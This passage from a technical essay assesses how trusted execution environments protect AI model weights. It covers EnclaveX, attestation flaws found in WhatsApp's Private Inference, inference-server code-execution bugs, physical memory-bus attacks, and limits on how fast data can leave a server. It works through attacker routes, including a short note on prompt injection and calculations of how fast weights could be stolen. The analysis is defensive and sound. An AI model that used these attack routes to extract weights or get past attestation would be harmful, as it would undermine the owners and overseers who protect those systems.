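Shrinking PyTorch would not affect any of this. A smaller TCB helps against the host mainly by reducing the number of inputs the host can feed into the VM. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues, eight of them severe, in the system that Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages. One issue involved such an input, the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware the machine has. The attestation measurement did not cover these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could describe fake devices, and the guest kernel would give those devices access to protected memory. Meta's new bootloader verifies the tables.

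Gramine-TDX's kernel accepts only one fixed arrangement of devices, which should leave less room for such attacks. But Gramine-TDX has no GPU access, so the owner of a large model has to harden Linux instead.

### EnclaveX and the cluster administrator

Large services usually run on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and distributes containers across many machines. Its administrators can use the command *kubectl exec* to open a command line inside a running container. If the container runs in a confidential VM, the command line opens inside the VM, where the administrator can read data as root, the most powerful user. The hardware doesn't prevent this because it blocks access only from outside the VM.

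*EnclaveX* tries to close this gap by running SCONE inside a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU. It releases keys to one approved program instead of to the whole VM:

1. The owner writes a policy listing the measurements to accept, and uploads it to a configuration and attestation service. This service runs in a TEE of its own, which the owner checks first.
2. As the VM starts, the hardware measures the firmware, and the firmware measures the guest kernel, which includes a module written for SCONE.
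3. The module asks the GPU driver to attest the GPU, and sends the reports for the VM and the GPU to the service.
4. If both match the policy, the service gives the module a signing key.
5. The module computes a hash of the machine-learning program and signs it. The service compares the hash with the policy and sends the program its decryption keys.

An administrator who opens a command line can start other programs, but these have the wrong hash, so they receive no keys. EnclaveX also disables memory dumps in the guest kernel, so the administrator cannot copy the approved program's memory.

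This protection is weaker than an SGX enclave's. SCONE runs here in "SIM" mode, which relies on the VM for memory encryption, leaves memory management to the guest kernel and passes system calls straight to it. The program and the administrator's command line therefore share a kernel that can read everything in the VM. Anyone who exploits a flaw in that kernel can read the weights, and so can a root user who finds another way to load code into it.

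EnclaveX reduces the number of people the owner has to trust, which is worthwhile, but it increases the amount of code they have to trust. As with any confidential VM, the owner has to trust the Linux guest, the GPU driver and firmware, and the inference server. EnclaveX adds SCONE, its kernel module and the attestation service. The paper concludes that EnclaveX "minimizes the trusted computing base", which a reader could easily take to mean less code. Two of the paper's four authors, Arnautov and Fetzer, are affiliated with Scontain, which sells SCONE.

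The team served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with NVIDIA's Triton inference server and found no measurable difference in speed between EnclaveX and a plain confidential VM. This is expected because SCONE does little in SIM mode once the program has started. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64, compared with an unprotected VM and GPU.

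Those losses are much larger than the 1–3% that Asad and Grunseid measured on newer GPUs. The test with the larger losses used a small model and short 128-token prompts, so the GPU spent relatively little time computing between encrypted transfers. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found less than 1% extra latency with a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

The team also did not run the full chain of checks in its attestation test. The server was a pre-production machine whose signature Intel's library could not verify, so the team skipped that check, along with some GPU measurements that its software did not recognise. It also gave the kernel module its signing key by hand. The extra step was fast in this test, adding about 0.015 seconds to the 1.16 seconds for the VM and GPU.

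A simpler defense against the cluster administrator is to leave out the command line, as Apple and Meta both do in their systems. A smaller TCB helps here if the removed code is what lets administrators in. Cutting a million lines from PyTorch, for example, would not disable *kubectl exec*.

### A remote user with a crafted request

The TEE offers almost no protection against a paying customer who attacks through the service's public interface. The customer's request arrives over an approved connection, and approved software processes it inside the TEE, where the weights are decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the protected program parses data could let an attacker run code inside the program or extract its memory. They list the Linux kernel, Docker, PyTorch and TensorFlow among the software whose flaws put the TEE at risk.

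Such flaws do turn up. Three kinds have been common in machine-learning software:

- **Loading a model file.** PyTorch's traditional file format relies on Python's *pickle*, which can run instructions hidden in a file when a program opens it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes using pickle to install backdoors and to swap a model's weights as it loads. PyTorch has a restricted mode that should accept only weights, but in April 2025 its developers disclosed that a crafted file could run code even in that mode. Version 2.6 fixed this.
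- **Handling network messages.** During 2025, vLLM's developers fixed several flaws in which certain multi-machine setups unpickled data from the network, so an attacker who could reach them could run code. In August 2025, NVIDIA fixed a chain of flaws in Triton that could let a remote user take over the server without logging in.
- **Decoding media.** In early 2026, vLLM fixed a flaw that could let a crafted video run code on servers that accept video input.

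The consequence is the same in each case. Code running as the inference server can read whatever the server can read, including the weights.

Flaws in the code that loads model files are a serious risk for a service that lets customers upload models or adapters. They matter less to an owner who serves only its own models, because an attacker would first have to tamper with a file, and authenticated encryption would reveal the tampering.

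Remote users can also attack through prompt injection, in which text in the input causes the model to do something its operator did not intend. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design that runs vLLM in a TDX virtual machine with an H100, excludes applications vulnerable to prompt injection from its threat model. A language model cannot normally read its own weights, so prompt injection alone should not expose them. The risk is greater if the server lets the model run code or use tools inside the same TEE.

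A smaller TCB helps most against remote users, of the attackers considered here. Using the small engine described earlier, or running the front end in a separate process or VM, would isolate the weights from video decoders and pickle readers.

A TEE can also make a successful attack harder to notice. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes watching the hosts for signs of compromise without collecting additional data from inside the confidential VMs. Only approved log entries and metrics can leave a VM. This helps protect users' privacy, but it gives defenders less evidence if someone takes over the inference server.

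### Why attestation still succeeds

As with Heartbleed, a vulnerable server still produces a valid attestation report, and exploiting the flaw later does not change the recorded hash. EnclaveX's benchmark used a Triton release from January 2025, before NVIDIA fixed the chain of flaws described above. An owner whose policy allowed that release would have sent it the keys.

Attestation can also succeed when the running code differs from what the owner approved. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system read a configuration file after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta could have added a setting that made the system load a malicious library at startup, and that library would have run under a valid report. Meta now limits these settings to safe characters and rejects dangerous settings.

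Another flaw was that the server's reports contained nothing unique to each connection, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once and copied its keys could have kept presenting the same report from a fake server. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the client in each report. A KMS with the same weakness would send the weights' key to anyone who had stolen an old temporary key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe attackers who start a retired enclave with a known flaw and use it to obtain keys, so the owner has to remove the old measurement from the KMS policy. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, with signatures that expire after 24 hours, and its base VM images expire within weeks even if nobody finds a flaw. A company with a large stack will need to withdraw old versions often. A small, stable loader might go for months without a new measurement,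 which gives its owner fewer chances to leave an old version on the approved list.

### A poisoned dependency

If an attacker puts malicious code into a library before the owner approves the library, the code runs inside the TEE and passes attestation. The TEE does not stop the code from reading the weights, but it can limit where the code sends data. It also stops anyone from swapping the library after the owner has recorded its hash.

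Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend including as little third-party content as possible by starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries that the program needs, and auditing them. A smaller TCB helps here because each library adds developers and a build system that an attacker could compromise.

The tools that build the image need the same attention. Their paper describes a 2016 demonstration in which an enclave's build tools were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with access to the network could have altered them. The build tools run outside the TEE, and most published counts of trusted code leave them out.

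Reproducible builds can detect this kind of tampering. Two parties compile the same source code separately and compare hashes of the results. Matching hashes confirm that the program was built from that source, but they do not reveal malicious code in the source. For a stack as large as PyTorch and its dependencies, far more people can compare hashes than can review the source code.

### Someone with physical access

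Encrypted memory only partly protects against people with physical access to the machine, a threat it was meant to address. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have recently published such attacks on SEV-SNP, SGX and TDX. In the TEE.fail attack of October 2025, researchers placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the keys that sign attestation reports.

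With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine TEE and ask the KMS for the weights. The attack would work regardless of how much software the real TEE contained. The owner can respond by accepting reports only from particular processors in guarded buildings. After the audit, Meta added controls over which processors its system trusts.

Meta notes that the memory on NVIDIA's H100 GPU is not encrypted. Meta relies partly on the chip's packaging and the memory's high speed to make the memory hard to tap. The links between H100s in Meta's system are also unencrypted, but a model server mainly sends intermediate results over them, so prompts are at more risk than weights.

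Many designs exclude physical attackers from their threat models. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude swapped GPUs and devices placed on the memory bus. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's system for running AI requests on its own servers, includes physical attackers. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and inspects the server again when it reaches the data centre.

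Apple also hides from its load balancers which user sent a request, so that someone who has broken into one server cannot steer a chosen person's requests to it. This limits the harm to users but does not protect the weights, because a thief can attack whichever server with a copy is easiest to reach.

### How companies limit the code they trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a program that does little more than receive encrypted weights and prompts, decrypt them and run the model. It contains no secrets, so all the parties can audit its source. It is also generic, unlike the single-model engine discussed earlier, so one audited program could serve many models without frequent changes. The paper gives principles and a reference design, but does not establish how small such a program could be if it included PyTorch or a GPU driver.

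Apple, working on its own hardware, went furthest in removing code. It built a cut-down operating system from parts of iOS and macOS, with no remote command line, no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging. The servers run only code that Apple has signed. Apple wrote the software that controls inference in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors, and the servers first process each request in a separate address space.

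Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts every component as part of the TCB, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application. This definition is much broader than EnclaveX's and more cautious, since Apple assumes that the TEE might fail to keep out the host. Apple also divides the software so that a dedicated process parses the network data, short-lived processes run inference, and a separate confidential VM with no outside input holds the keys. The inference software still needs access to the weights.

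Meta kept more standard software but trimmed it. Its guest is a hardened Linux system from which Meta removed all non-essential services and the ordinary network interfaces. Meta also removed unnecessary dependencies from vLLM, which runs the model, and loads the model from a file format that, unlike pickle, cannot contain code.

Google uses an SEV-SNP virtual machine for the front end of its Private AI Compute service and runs the models on its own AI chips, TPUs. Each server must pass attestation before joining the service. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, but its review did not cover the SEV-SNP platform. The AI company Cohere sells a service that runs inference in a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel's attestation service as the independent party that checks the virtual machine.

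| System | Hardware | Main limits on trusted code | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Any suitable TEE | A generic loader with few third-party parts | A design paper; it recommends that all parties can audit the source |
| Apple, own servers | Apple chips | Cut-down operating system, signed code only | Published software images and some source code |
| Apple, on Google Cloud | TDX and NVIDIA GPUs | Separate parsing process; separate VM for keys | All binaries, once published |
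| Meta | SEV-SNP and H100 | Trimmed Linux and vLLM in a container | Binaries, for eligible researchers |
| *OpenPcc* | TDX and H100 | None on the size of the stack; runs vLLM | Source code and reproducible builds |

*OpenPcc* criticises Apple's original system because the company that runs the service also makes the hardware that attests to it. On Google Cloud, Apple now requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. For weights, using independent vendors helps mainly when the owner rents someone else's machines. An owner that designs its own chips has no outside chip designer to distrust, though it may have reason to distrust some of its own employees.

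### RAND's advice

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for models. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers that range from leading hacking groups and state-sponsored teams to the most capable nation-states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, where it is available, and sets three conditions:

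- The TEE has to include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights has to be generated and stored inside the TEE.
- The owner has to specify, audit and sign the code in advance, and the audit has to confirm that the code does not leak the weights.

An ordinary confidential VM with PyTorch does not meet these conditions. The recent attacks on memory buses cast doubt on the physical protection of current server processors. A cloud provider's KMS keeps the key outside the TEE. The owner can specify and sign any amount of code, but auditing more than three million lines for possible leaks is much harder, even if AI tools do most of the reading. RAND's audit condition is therefore the strongest official reason to want a small TCB around model weights. At SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights,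 and a smaller stack would give that team less to search.

Besides using TEEs, RAND advises companies to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people access them, and harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the model. Even a perfect TEE for inference would do little to protect the weights if an engineer could copy them from a training cluster or a backup. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights inside a TEE from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot read them directly.

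### Limiting what can leave

The weights of a large model take up far more space than passwords or signing keys. Heartbleed could leak a private key in a single 64-kilobyte reply. A terabyte of weights is about 16 million times as much data as that reply, and stealing it at 1 MB per second would take about 11.6 days.

A limit on outgoing data therefore gives defenders time to notice the theft, whichever of the millions of lines of code contained the flaw. The limit need not disrupt normal service, since at roughly four bytes per token, 1 MB per second is enough for about 250,000 tokens of text a second. A server that returns images or video needs a higher limit.

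The calculation depends on several assumptions that a thief would try to break:

- **Size.** The 70 GB model from the previous section would take only 19 hours. A thief could also reduce 16-bit weights to 4 bits each before sending them, at some cost in quality, which would cut the 11.6 days to about three.
- **Number of servers.** If the limit applies to each server separately, an attacker who controls 100 of them could take a different part of the model from each and finish in under three hours. The limit has to cover the whole fleet.
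- **Patience.** A slow leak may go unnoticed for weeks if it looks like ordinary traffic, so someone also has to watch the totals.

Restricting the form of the output can slow a thief much further. If a trusted component lets out only valid tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, or two bytes. At 100 tokens a second, a customer could extract about 200 bytes a second, so a terabyte would take roughly 150 years. A thousand accounts working together could do it in about eight weeks, which is a reason to limit each account and look for groups of accounts that act alike.

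Meta already limits what can leave its system, although it does so to protect users' messages. Traffic enters and leaves the VM through a few controlled paths, and Meta relies on the container and network controls to limit what a compromised package could send out. The model can send at most five web search queries per prompt, each of up to 100 characters. The owner of a model's weights could apply similar limits to every path out of a server that holds them, including logs, metrics and error messages.

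Where the owner enforces the limit matters as much as how high it is set. If the inference server counts its own traffic, an attacker who takes over the server can turn off the counter. Counting in a separate VM or a network device is safer, and the byte-counting software can be very small. It works even when the replies are encrypted for the user, because it only measures how much data passes. A component that checks whether the output consists of valid tokens needs access to the unencrypted replies, so it has to run inside the protected area.

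A network limit is least effective against a dishonest cloud operator who has also found a flaw in the server. Code in a confidential VM can write to memory that it shares with the host, so the compromised server could copy the weights there at close to memory speed without using the network. The operator could then save them to a disk and carry it out of the building. A smaller TCB helps most against this attacker, because the owner depends on the TEE's software having no exploitable flaw.
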